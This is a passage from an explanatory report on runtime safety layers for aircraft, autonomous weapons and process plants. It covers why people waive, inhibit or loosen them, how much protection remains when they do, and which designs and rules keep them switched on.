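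*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced by AGORA, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon covered and the expected duration. Having to give a reason would have helped in a case like Guam, where the FAA couldn't document why it had inhibited the warning system. However, stating an expected duration doesn't make the waiver expire, and the Secretary can put details in a classified annex.

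Nobody outside the government knows how often the Pentagon has used the waiver. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. The outlet noted that either no weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive. The Congressional Research Service (2026) described the waiver as still available in March 2026.

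The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Donald Trump signed on June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. By early December the Pentagon had not announced a replacement, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

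Members of Congress have tried to influence the new rules. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an adversary might manipulate autonomous weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. This danger also matters when setting safety thresholds, because an enemy who learns that a system fires on weak evidence can deliberately supply that evidence.

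*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has gone further. Its draft of the next defence authorisation act would put the senior review into law and require mechanisms that let human operators intervene or take manual control. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer of 2026 it was uncertain whether the Senate's language would survive.

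### The January 2026 strategy on waiving requirements

The Pentagon had already changed its general approach to testing AI in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a department-wide AI strategy for what now calls itself the Department of War. The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate when these inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that come from the department's own policies rather than from law.

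Directive 3000.09 is one of those policies. On a broad reading, the board could waive the testing rules that the directive's urgent-need waiver leaves in place. The law on notifying Congress might not apply to such a decision, because it covers waivers "under" the directive. But the memo doesn't mention the directive, and there is no public record of the board waiving the directive's requirements. The Senate committee's proposal would settle part of this question by writing a review into law, which the board could not waive.

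The memo tells officials to approach risk "as if we were at war" and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define alignment, which could mean that an AI system behaves as intended or that different offices agree with one another. On either reading, the memo makes a single judgment in advance, though the balance of risks would normally depend on the system. An office assistant's poor summary is easy to correct, whereas a weapon that misidentifies an aircraft may kill the aircraft's crew.

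The memo also sets a target of putting the newest commercial AI models into use within 30 days of public release. If a weapon relied on such a model, each update could change how the weapon behaves near its safety limits, so the directive's testing rules would apply again. Thirty days is little time for realistic flight or live-fire tests. However, most of the projects in the memo are about planning, intelligence and office work, and the memo contains no instruction to loosen a runtime safety layer.

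There is also a reasonable argument for the strategy, since duplicated paperwork can delay a useful system without making it safer, and soldiers may die waiting for it. A board that removed only such duplication would not harm safety, but the memo puts data-sharing disputes and weapons testing in the same category. In a speech on the strategy, Hegseth said that barriers including testing were "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Testing does create a risk when it delays a system that would have worked, but the department needs it to find out whether the system works.

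### Informal loosening in the field

Combat units can loosen safeguards without going through any such board. In the Ukraine war, operators have flown commercial drones after removing the manufacturers' built-in flight restrictions. The manufacturers designed those restrictions for peacetime airspace, so removing them on a battlefield doesn't necessarily make the drone more dangerous to its operators.

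In a more troubling case, people reportedly moved a threshold in the Israeli army's Lavender system under pressure for results. Lavender selects targets and is not a runtime safety layer, so it is relevant here only as a parallel.

In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* as software that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. Personnel chose the score above which a person became a potential target. One officer recalled constant pressure to produce more targets, and said that on days with too few high-scoring targets, they lowered the threshold and attacked.

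If the account is accurate, the targets the army added later would have been identified less reliably than the earlier ones, because their scores had fallen below the old threshold. An error rate measured at that threshold would understate the errors among them, so the officers' estimate that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases can't be applied to them.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and no public record of the threshold settings exists, so outsiders can't resolve the disagreement. A log of each threshold change, with the time and the person responsible, would show whether the threshold changed when commanders asked for more targets.

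### Why people notice delay more than prevented accidents

Pilots notice a safety layer's interruptions more than the crashes it prevents, and commanders see other safeguards the same way. A crew that delays an attack may have to explain the delay to a superior immediately. If an identification check delays 1,000 engagements and prevents one friendly-fire death, a commander may receive 1,000 complaints and no report of the death it prevented.

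Auto-GCAS is unusual because its successes are visible, as in the video of the rescue over Arizona, whereas there is no comparable video of an air-defence crew correctly holding its fire.

Official reporting rules can widen this gap. In November 2026, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force coordinating the Pentagon's counter-drone work. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his memo promised "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The article mentions no matching requirement to record an approval that leads to an accident.

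Under these rules, an official who refuses a request creates a record of possible harm, even if the refusal was correct, while an official who approves it creates no such record unless something goes wrong. The January AI strategy has a similar imbalance. It measures deployment speed, the use of AI systems and their effect on missions, but the unclassified memo sets no measure for accidents or near misses.

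Recording delays is still useful because leaders need figures on the harm from both delays and mistakes to compare the two. Drones have flown over US bases in growing numbers, and a slow approval could let an attack succeed. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a task force spokesperson who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

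Repeated success makes an exception seem safer than it is. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing all seven aboard. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but each time they analysed it and judged it acceptable, and the shuttle flew again, so the standard of acceptable damage shifted flight by flight. Vaughan argued that the engineers were mostly following their organisation's rules.

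A run of safe outcomes is weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. If each use of a bypass has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident, a unit that uses it 50 times still has about a 60 percent chance of avoiding one. Even after 50 safe uses, the true risk could be as high as about 6 percent per use, at 95 percent confidence, so the unit's members would have little reason to feel safe despite their experience.

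Vaughan studied one civilian organisation after a disaster, when the warning signs were easier to recognise, so her account doesn't prove that combat units behave the same way. But the Patriot case fits her account in one respect. The IFF system had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting repair. Because a transponder failure in an exercise kills no one, the next exercise can go ahead with the same fault.

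Friendly fire can reverse these incentives because it produces named victims, grieving families and an official inquiry. Commanders then have a strong reason to restrict automation, as the response to the Patriot deaths shows. This correction depends on people seeing an accident and attributing it to the system, so it is less likely after an unreported near miss.

The Senate committee's draft would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in autonomous weapons and military AI. That would give officials evidence of danger before anyone died. The draft would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

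## What is left of the safety guarantee after a layer is loosened or switched off

A commander who loosens or switches off a safety layer has to judge how much protection remains. Overriding the layer, inhibiting it and widening its threshold each break a different condition of its mathematical guarantee. The number of crashes that follow also depends on when the layer is off, because an hour without it is much more dangerous in a low-level attack than at high altitude.

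### The guarantee and its conditions

Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the aircraft at time *t*, including its position, speed and attitude. *C* is the set of allowed states, here every state in which the aircraft is clear of the ground. *W* is the range of disturbances the engineers have assumed, such as winds of up to 30 knots, and *S* is the recoverable set. The guarantee is:

For every starting state *x*(0) in *S*, every series of commands from the primary controller and every disturbance within *W*, the state *x*(*t*) stays in *C* at all later times, provided that

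- the monitor is active and hands control to the fallback before the state leaves *S*, and
- the fallback runs until the recovery is complete.

A state belongs to *S* if the fallback, starting there, can keep the aircraft in *C* for a fixed time, say ten seconds, whatever disturbance within *W* occurs. By the end of that time, it must also bring the aircraft into a smaller set where the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely. For a car, the smaller set could be every state in which it has stopped short of the wall. An aircraft can't stop, so its engineers might use circles flown at a safe height.

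Singletary and colleagues state a theorem that, in a model without disturbances, the fallback never takes a system out of *S*. Suppose an aircraft has a safe ten-second path into the smaller set and follows it for one second. Nine seconds of the path remain, and the aircraft can then stay inside the smaller set for one more second. It still has a safe ten-second path, so it is still in *S*, and the same reasoning applies at every later moment.

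This argument assumes a perfect prediction of the path, but a computer calculates it only at separate points. Hobbs and colleagues note that the aircraft could in principle leave *C* between two points, though they consider the approximation good enough for most practical purposes.

### Which condition each change removes

| Change | Condition it removes | When the guarantee applies again |
|---|---|---|
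| Override | The fallback runs until the recovery is complete | When the monitor can trip again, if the aircraft is still in *S* |
| Inhibit | The monitor is active | When someone switches the layer back on, if the aircraft is in *S* at that moment |
| Threshold widening beyond the boundary of *S* | The monitor hands over before the state leaves *S* | When engineers restore the old setting or prove that a larger set is recoverable |

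The proof doesn't cover what the pilot does after cancelling the recovery. The layer trips close to the edge of *S*, so little margin is left at that point. In the 30-degree dive used earlier, the aircraft descends 125 metres for every second the pilot delays the recovery.

While the layer is off, nothing limits the primary controller. Switching it back on doesn't necessarily restore the guarantee, since the aircraft may already be in a dive from which the fallback can't recover. This could happen if the pilot notices the danger late and only then reaches for the switch.

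### Widening the threshold inside and beyond the boundary

Engineers can often loosen a threshold a little without losing any guarantee they have proved. In the same dive, a 5 g pull needs 210 metres, and the four invented allowances for error add another 176 metres. If those allowances are the largest errors that can occur, the fallback always works from 386 metres or higher.

The table shows the effect of lowering the height at which the layer trips, assuming that the errors are independent and that each is equally likely to take any value from zero to its allowance.

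| Height at which the layer trips | Does the proof cover it? | Recoveries that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 440 metres | Yes, with 54 metres to spare | None |
| 390 metres | Yes, with 4 metres to spare | None |
| 360 metres | No | About 1 percent |
| 340 metres | No | About 7.5 percent |

Changing the setting from 440 to 390 metres gives the pilot another 0.4 seconds of free flying, and the proof still holds. But the spare 50 metres also covered mistakes in the proof's assumptions. If the terrain map could be 60 metres too low instead of the assumed 30, the boundary would be at 416 metres, and the aircraft would be safe with the old setting but not with the new one.

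The proof does not apply below 386 metres, but 99 percent of recoveries from 360 metres would still succeed. People are therefore unlikely to notice from experience that they have crossed the boundary. After 100 recoveries from 360 metres, there would be about a 38 percent chance that none had failed.

The new setting may still be safe without the proof. According to Hobbs and colleagues, methods that calculate a safe set in advance may greatly underestimate the largest set that could be safe, so the real boundary may lie well beyond the proven one. If engineers can prove that a larger set is safe, they can loosen the threshold and keep the guarantee. Until they do, the evidence that the new setting is safe is statistical.

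Auto-GCAS already offers pilots a wider threshold in its "min" mode. Hobbs and colleagues describe even the normal mode's safety buffers as adequate only for most cases, so the fielded system approximates the strict guarantee.

### Why it matters when the layer is off

The guarantee is all or nothing, but a commander also needs an estimate of how many crashes the layer will still prevent. That share, the effective protection, is:

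effective protection = *d* × P(layer on, given a hazard)

Here *d* is the detection rate, the share of hazards that the layer detects and recovers from when it is on. The second term is the chance that the layer is on when a hazard occurs, which can differ greatly from the share of flying time with the layer on.

If a layer detects 98 percent of hazards but is off for 5 percent of flying time, the protection it gives depends on when it is off. If pilots switch it off at times unrelated to danger, it is on for 95 percent of hazards, and the effective protection is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 percent. If it is off for half of all hazards, the protection is 0.98 × 0.5, or 49 percent. Of every 100 hazards that would have ended in a crash without the layer, about 7 still do in the first case and 51 in the second, compared with 2 if the layer were always on.

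Half of the hazards can fall within 5 percent of the time only if that time is much more dangerous than the rest. Let *u* be the share of time the layer is off, and let *r* be the hazard rate per hour with the layer off divided by the rate with it on. The share of hazards that occur with the layer off is:

*ur* / (*ur* + 1 − *u*)

The next table keeps the off-time at 5 percent and changes only *r*.

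| How dangerous an hour with the layer off is, compared with other hours | Share of hazards with the layer off | Effective protection |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5% | 93% |
| 2 times | 10% | 89% |
| 5 times | 21% | 78% |
| 10 times | 34% | 64% |
| 19 times | 50% | 49% |

The ratio could be as large as 19 if pilots switch the layer off mainly for strafing and low-level flying, because a fighter spends much of a sortie too high to hit the ground within seconds. No public data give the ratio for any air force, so 49 percent is an illustration, not an estimate for the F-16.

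Switching off a safety layer over an area can have the same effect as switching it off for a period. At Guam, warnings still worked only over open ocean, so the system protected almost no one from hitting a hill.

A squadron that reports its layer as on for 95 percent of flying hours could therefore have protection from zero to 98 percent. It would be zero only if every hazard occurred during the other 5 percent of hours. To narrow the range, analysts need to know whether the layer was on during dangerous moments, including near misses.

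The formula also uses a single detection rate for all hazards. If the layer works less well in steep mountains, and pilots leave it off over flat ground, the real protection will be lower than the formula gives. Widening the threshold also reduces *d*, so a squadron that both widens the threshold and switches the layer off loses protection from each change.

### Missed hazards and false trips in process plants

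Automatic safety functions in chemical and oil plants do a similar job to a runtime safety layer, and the plants' engineers routinely calculate the effect of switching one off. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of a pipeline whose downstream section can withstand only 48 bar. When two of three pressure transmitters detect that pressure, the logic closes two valves, either of which can stop the flow.

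Plant engineers measure the risk of a missed hazard as the probability of failure on demand, the average chance that a safety function won't work when it is needed. They call a false trip a spurious trip, and usually call an inhibit a bypass. IEC 61511, the process industry's international standard for safety instrumented systems, requires engineers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each function. Ye writes that they often neglect this requirement, even though frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust and may lead them to bypass the function, sometimes permanently.

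Engineers can trade missed hazards against false trips by changing how many sensors must agree before the system trips. In one-out-of-two voting, either of two sensors can trip the system, so it still works if one fails to detect the hazard, but either one can also cause a false trip. In two-out-of-three voting, any two of three sensors must agree. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that this arrangement can tolerate one failure of either kind.

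The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an example with pressure transmitters. Each one develops a hidden dangerous fault about once in two million hours, and technicians test it once a year. A fault starts at a random point in the year, so it goes unnoticed for half a year on average. For a single transmitter, the probability of failure on demand is therefore roughly:

(5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour) × (4,380 hours) ≈ 0.0022, or about 1 in 450

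The example also assumes that 10 percent of faults have a common cause and disable all the transmitters at once. Its published result for two-out-of-three voting is 0.000236. The table applies the same formulas and inputs to the other two arrangements, and uses Ye's formulas for false trips. Each transmitter also has a fault that would cause a false trip about once every two million hours.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure when needed | False trips caused by transmitter faults |
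|---|---|---|
| One transmitter | 1 in 450 | One in 230 years |
| One-out-of-two | 1 in 4,400 | One in 110 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 1 in 4,200 | One in 2,300 years |

Adding a second transmitter makes a missed hazard about ten times less likely but doubles the false trips. With a third transmitter and two-out-of-three voting, the plant keeps almost all of that safety and has about a twentieth as many false trips. The ratio depends on how engineers model common-cause failures. One method that Lundteigen and Rausand compare would double the false-trip rate for two-out-of-three voting, but the rate would still be far lower than with one or two transmitters.

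Even rates this low can matter, because a plant can have many such functions. With 100 of them, transmitter faults alone would cause a false trip about every 14 months under one-out-of-two voting and about every 23 years under two-out-of-three.

Voting can remove a false trip caused by a faulty sensor or computer, but not one caused by a misleading signal that all the sensors respond to. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of sunlight that sets off a fire detector and a real flame from welding. Most nuisance fly-ups are more like the welding flame than a broken transmitter. If an F-16 had three identical monitors, all three would detect the same dive and trigger the same early fly-up.

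### How bypass hours enter the sum

A function that someone has bypassed is certain to fail if a hazard occurs, so bypass time can quickly outweigh the failures of the equipment. In *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) divide a function's unavailability into three parts:

- hidden faults that routine tests reveal
- hidden faults that the tests miss, such as a blocked gas detector that technicians test through a separate port
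- known downtime, when people have taken the function out of service for testing or repair

Some analysts leave known downtime out of their main measure because they assume that people take extra precautions while a safety function is off. Lundteigen and Rausand include it in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*. This choice can affect the result more than the number of sensors does.

Hidden faults make the two-out-of-three group above unavailable for an average of about two hours a year. If operators also bypass the whole group for two hours a year, its chance of failing when needed doubles. With about 17 hours of bypass a year, the group is no better than a single transmitter that nobody bypasses.

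Bypassing only one of the three transmitters adds much less risk. If the logic then requires the other two to agree, the chance of failure during the bypass is about 1 in 230. One day a year like this adds less than a hundredth of the risk added by a day with the whole group bypassed. An inhibit limited to one faulty input can therefore preserve most of the protection, provided the remaining inputs are adequate.

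The 61508 Association calculates that the whole function, including the logic and valves, has a 1 in 777 chance of failure. The chance rises to 1 in 295 when the calculation allows for imperfect tests and more common-cause failures, so 1 in 777 is optimistic even before anyone bypasses the function.

Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis, says engineers often use 72 hours as the longest permitted repair time. The figure comes from letting equipment that fails on Friday evening wait for Monday's day shift. If operators bypass the safety function for 72 hours every year, its chance of failure rises from 1 in 777 to about 1 in 105.

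Bridges (2022), in *Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed*, works backward from an allowed rise in the function's average chance of failure to a limit on bypass time. He lets that chance triple before he considers the function to have dropped to the next lower grade.

| Chance of failure without a bypass | Limit with bypass time included | Time allowed in bypass |
|---|---|---|
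| 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 73 days |
| 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 7.3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 0.73 days, or about 17.5 hours |

The more reliable a safety function is, the less bypass time it takes to invalidate its reliability rating. For example, if a fighter's safety layer misses 2 percent of hazards when it is on, having it off for another 2 percent of hazards roughly doubles the number of crashes.

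In Marszal's reading, IEC 61511 requires a plant to define the longest time a system may stay in bypass while production continues, and to provide other measures that keep the process safe during that time. According to Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, the standard allows a plant to keep running with a device in bypass only after a hazards analysis.

If no working device does the same job, a person usually takes over, with written instructions on which reading to watch, at what value to act and what to do. Marszal stresses that the plant must also check whether a person could act in time. This is hard to guarantee in a fighter, because the pilot may be disoriented or unconscious.

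Bridges's limits are also based on the assumption that hazards are spread evenly over the year, but they may be more likely during the hours spent in bypass. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* notes that plants use bypasses during start-up and process transitions, as well as for repairs and tests. Lundteigen and Rausand say that the risk of a hazardous event rises during start-up. A false trip can itself lead to this riskier period, because the plant has to start up again afterwards.

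Suppose a hazard is ten times as likely in each of the 72 hours in bypass as in any other hour. By the earlier formula, almost 8 percent of hazards would then occur while the function was off. The function's chance of failing when needed would be about 1 in 13, compared with 1 in 105 if hazards were spread evenly.

### When the safety case no longer matches the system

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an AI controller under a runtime safety layer, the argument may be that the layer keeps the aircraft safe whatever the AI commands. The engineers then don't have to verify the AI to the standard it would need without the layer.

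Once someone switches the layer off, this argument for accepting the AI no longer works. The AI may still fly well, but the safety case contains little independent evidence that it will. Suppose that an AI without a layer would fly into the ground once in 1,000 hours. A layer that prevents 98 percent of those crashes reduces the rate to one in 50,000 hours. With the layer off for 5 percent of the time, the two cases above give very different results:

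| Use of the layer | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|
| Always on | 50,000 hours |
| Off 5% of the time, unrelated to danger | About 14,500 hours |
| Off 5% of the time, covering half of all hazards | About 2,000 hours |
| Always off | 1,000 hours |

A figure of 50,000 hours in the safety case would be wrong for the last three rows, even if every test result in the safety case were correct. The engineers may not know the 1,000-hour figure, because the layer made it unnecessary to measure. They may also have updated the AI many times without fully verifying it again, relying on the layer to contain any new faults.

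When a human pilot switches off Auto-GCAS, the Air Force can roughly estimate the risk of flying without it, because it has decades of accident records from before the system existed. A new AI controller has no such record, so the risk of running it without its safety layer is harder to estimate.

Test hours flown with the layer on show how safe the AI and the layer are together, not how safe the AI is alone. Suppose an AI flies 1,000 hours without a crash and the layer trips 20 times. Without the layer, some or all of those 20 events might have been crashes. Engineers can't tell how many from the absence of crashes, because each trip cut short what the AI would have done next.

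Hours in which the layer did nothing are more useful. If it never tripped or altered a command in the 1,000 hours, the AI flew exactly as it would have flown alone, so the hours are evidence about the AI in those conditions. Even so, 1,000 hours without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about one in 330 hours, at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a claim of one crash in 50,000 hours would take about 150,000 hours without a crash or an intervention.

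If a layer blends commands, like the one Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A, engineers would have to check for small corrections as well as full interventions. Those flights tested the layer, so they provide almost no evidence of how safe the flying would have been without it. The number of automatic trips in the AI dogfights is unpublished, so outsiders also can't tell how much of that flying is evidence about the AI alone.

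Loosening a safety layer's threshold lets the AI control the aircraft in conditions that earlier tests didn't cover, however many hours it flew without triggering the layer. Suppose the layer used to take over at 440 metres in a given dive and now waits until 360. During the tests, the AI never controlled the aircraft between those heights in that dive, because the layer would already have taken over. Under the new setting it will, so the engineers need to test the AI in that region and check that the fallback still works from 360 metres.

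## How designers and organisations keep safety layers switched on

The most direct way to keep a safety layer switched on is to give people less reason to switch it off. Engineers can make the layer intervene later or less abruptly. Organisations can control who may weaken it and for how long, and regulators can refuse to approve a layer that trips too often. None of the studies or rules discussed below compares how often people switched a layer off with and without the remedy, so the evidence for each remedy is indirect.

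### Waiting until terrain blocks every escape path

A multi-trajectory system predicts several escape paths and takes over only when terrain blocks all of them. Like NASA's light-aircraft system, it can turn to escape, so it can wait even after a straight climb would no longer clear the terrain.

*Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) describes tests of this idea on a Learjet in 2015. The aircraft flew at about 15,000 feet while the software compared its position with simulated mountains from a digital map. One version predicted a straight climb and a level turn to each side, and another added climbing turns both ways. When every path led to a collision, the software flew the one with the longest time left before impact, with a planned margin of half a second.

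In tests of the five-path version, the climbing turns cleared the simulated terrain in all 17 runs with data, by 47 to 373 feet. The straight climb cleared it in only 1 of 12. During the straight climb, the software controlled the g-load instead of the climb angle, and the aircraft didn't hold the angle the prediction assumed. A system that waits for the last open path has no alternative if its prediction for that path is wrong. Even the successful recoveries left no more than 0.3 seconds of available reaction time. This left little room for error, though it probably would not have annoyed F-16 pilots, because it is well under the 1.5 seconds they accept.

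Trombetta also varied the size of the safety buffer around the aircraft. The points on the terrain map were about 295 feet apart, so a buffer with a 100-foot radius could pass between two of them. With that buffer, the software failed to detect the collision in time in 3 of 5 runs of one scenario. Engineers who shrink a buffer to prevent nuisance activations may also need a more detailed map.

A second team flew the Learjet with five paths, a more detailed model of the aircraft and a 200-foot buffer added to the terrain. Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, reports that the aircraft cleared the terrain in every case when the software updated its paths 12.5 times a second. This is surprising because the largest error in the predicted path exceeded 300 feet in 117 of 120 test runs, and in 54 of them the aircraft ended up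 closer to the terrain than predicted. Because the predictions ran 30 seconds ahead, much of the error may have built up after the aircraft passed the nearest terrain. More runs would show whether the 200-foot buffer is enough.

The crews saw no nuisance activations when they flew past terrain on one side or along a low-level route. One reason is that the software kept treating a steep turn towards the terrain as an available escape, although the pilots said they would never consider it. Including that turn delays activation, but if it is the last escape left, the aircraft will make a turn that looks wrong to an alert pilot, who may then cancel it.

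A safety layer can also become a nuisance by keeping control too long, even if it takes over at the right moment. The pilots often cancelled the end of a recovery because they felt safe and didn't want to wait for the software to level the aircraft. At higher speeds, the software levelled off abruptly enough to make crews sick and trip the Learjet's own safety system.

These tests involved only a few pilots, who knew they were testing the system, and neither project studied whether crews would leave the system on in service. Extra paths don't solve every nuisance problem. NASA's light-aircraft system has three, and Hook and colleagues still estimated that it would activate twice per flight hour, because a landing aircraft eventually runs out of escape paths however many the software predicts. The evidence is better in open country. LeClair and colleagues concluded from their flight tests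 that a light aircraft with several paths to choose from may need much less g for a low-nuisance recovery than engineers had thought.

### A nuisance-free design that predicts no path

Predicting several paths many times a second takes computing power, which can force engineers to use a simplified model of the aircraft. Altunkaya and Özkol propose a design that needs no predicted path. It uses a control barrier function, a formula for the aircraft's distance from a limit, to restrict the controls as that distance shrinks.

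A simplified version shows how this works. Let *h* be the aircraft's height above the safety buffer and *a* its upward acceleration. The controls must always satisfy:

*a* + 2*p* × (rate of change of *h*) + *p*² × *h* ≥ 0

When the aircraft is high above the ground, the last term is large and the system does not restrict the pilot. In a dive, the middle term is negative, and the sum falls to zero as *h* shrinks. The system must then command enough upward acceleration to keep the sum from going below zero. The setting *p* determines whether the recovery starts early and gently or late and hard. The table applies the formula to two dives at 250 metres per second, assuming the aircraft can accelerate upwards immediately.

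| Dive angle | Setting *p* (per second) | Height above the buffer when the system starts to act | Greatest upward acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 0.5 | 500 metres | 2.3 g |
| 30 degrees | 1 | 250 metres | 4.7 g |
| 10 degrees | 1 | 87 metres | 1.6 g |
| 10 degrees | 2.9 | 30 metres | 4.7 g |

A setting of 1 produces a hard, late recovery in the steep dive. In the shallow dive, the same setting starts a gentle recovery at 87 metres, although a harder one could have started at 30 metres. An alert pilot would probably consider this early recovery a nuisance. Altunkaya and Özkol therefore made the settings change with the aircraft's pitch, bank and speed, and used optimisation to find suitable values in advance. A second set of barrier functions keeps the recovery within limits on g-load, bank and the angle between wing and airflow.

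In computer simulations of an F-16, the system prevented a crash in 849 of 850 randomly chosen dives. At 95 percent confidence, the true failure rate for such dives could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. The design is nuisance-free in the sense that it recovers as late and as hard as the limits allow, but no pilot has rated these recoveries or had the chance to switch the system off.

### Blending commands on the X-62A

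Guardrails, the layer that Singletary and colleagues tested on the X-62A, also relies on control barrier functions, but it does predict a path. As far as the researchers know, it was the first such system to fly on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Its fallback is a 180-degree turn at constant height, in whichever direction is shorter.

Many times a second, the software simulates this turn from the aircraft's present state. Let *h* measure how far the aircraft is inside a limit, such as its height above a minimum altitude. The software finds the smallest value of *h* along the simulated path, and also checks how far the end of the path lies inside the smaller safe set from the earlier definition of the guarantee. The lower of the two results is the safety margin, *h*ᵢ:

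*h*ᵢ(*x*) = min { *h*_b(state after *T* seconds of the fallback), smallest *h* during those *T* seconds }

Here *x* is the present state, and *h*_b is the measure for the smaller set. The present state is recoverable if *h*ᵢ is zero or more. The researchers call the recoverable set the implicit safe set because the software only tests whether the aircraft is in it now, without calculating the whole set. Calculating the whole set becomes impractical for a model with as many variables as an aircraft needs.

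The software then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−β × *h*ᵢ)

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 at the boundary. Engineers choose β, which sets how suddenly the fallback takes over. The values of β below are invented and assume the margin is measured in feet.

| Margin left | Fallback's share, β = 0.01 | Fallback's share, β = 0.03 |
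|---|---|---|
| 300 feet | 5% | Almost none |
| 200 feet | 14% | 0.2% |
| 100 feet | 37% | 5% |
| 50 feet | 61% | 22% |
| 0 feet | 100% | 100% |

The lower value gives the pilot a gradual push that starts early, while the higher one lets the pilot fly freely for longer but then takes control away more abruptly. With blending, engineers still have to trade early intervention against abrupt intervention, but they can pick a point in between.

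The five flights took place between September 9 and 20, 2024. In the altitude tests, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between the two limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot kept partial control throughout. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ quickly fell back towards zero.

In another test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, the edge of a permitted area. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it, but the aircraft barely responded because the fallback had almost full control.

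The hardest tests combined a geofence, an altitude floor and a 4 g limit. In one, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it inside the geofence. A level turn at that bank takes about 3.9 g, so an aircraft already at the floor would have almost no g left for climbing. The aircraft still stayed within both position limits in all fourteen scenarios. It exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the software limited the commanded g-load and the real aircraft overshot the command.

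The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. Guardrails began to act relatively far from the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. Giving the fallback more control near the floor could reduce the bouncing, but the researchers had decided that the pilot should keep enough authority there. The software modelled the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. Guardrails also did not prevent the aircraft from losing speed rapidly in some tests.

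For a fighter attacking at low level, the early activation is the most serious of these problems, since the pilot would feel resistance on passes that were still safe. The tests took place thousands of feet up, against limits that existed only in software, so they don't show how pilots would react to that resistance in ordinary flying. They also didn't measure whether pilots would switch the system off, since the pilots' job was to push against the limits with it on. Singletary also heads 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology for sale, so independent tests would be valuable.

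### Selectable modes and time limits

Even a well-tuned safety layer will sometimes be wrong for the mission, and a pilot who can only turn it on or off may turn it off. Auto-GCAS's "min" mode provides a setting in between. Pilots who would otherwise have switched the system off may use this mode instead, but so may pilots who would have left it in normal mode.

In an invented example, the normal mode prevents 98 percent of ground collisions and the "min" mode prevents 70 percent. If pilots face 80 percent of their hazards in normal mode and 20 percent with the system off, the system prevents 78 percent of collisions. If pilots use "min" for half of the time they would have had the system off, protection rises to 85 percent. But if they also use "min" instead of normal mode for 30 percent of all hazards, protection falls to 77 percent, slightly worse than without the extra mode. The pilot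 surveys didn't measure which mode pilots use in dangerous flying.

A time limit addresses a different problem, which is that people forget to switch the layer back on. Suppose a pilot needs the layer off for 10 minutes, starting halfway through a two-hour flight, and forgets to restore it one time in three. Each lapse leaves it off for the remaining hour, so it is off for about 27 minutes on average. If the layer switches back on automatically after 15 minutes, the average falls to about 12.

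The timer does not remove the reason crews inhibit the alerts. The crews in Alaska could get alerts for most of a low flight, so they would have had to press the switch again every 15 minutes and might soon have done so without thinking. The safety board's recommendation against indefinite inhibits is therefore most useful when combined with better alert thresholds. No before-and-after figures show how much difference a time limit makes.

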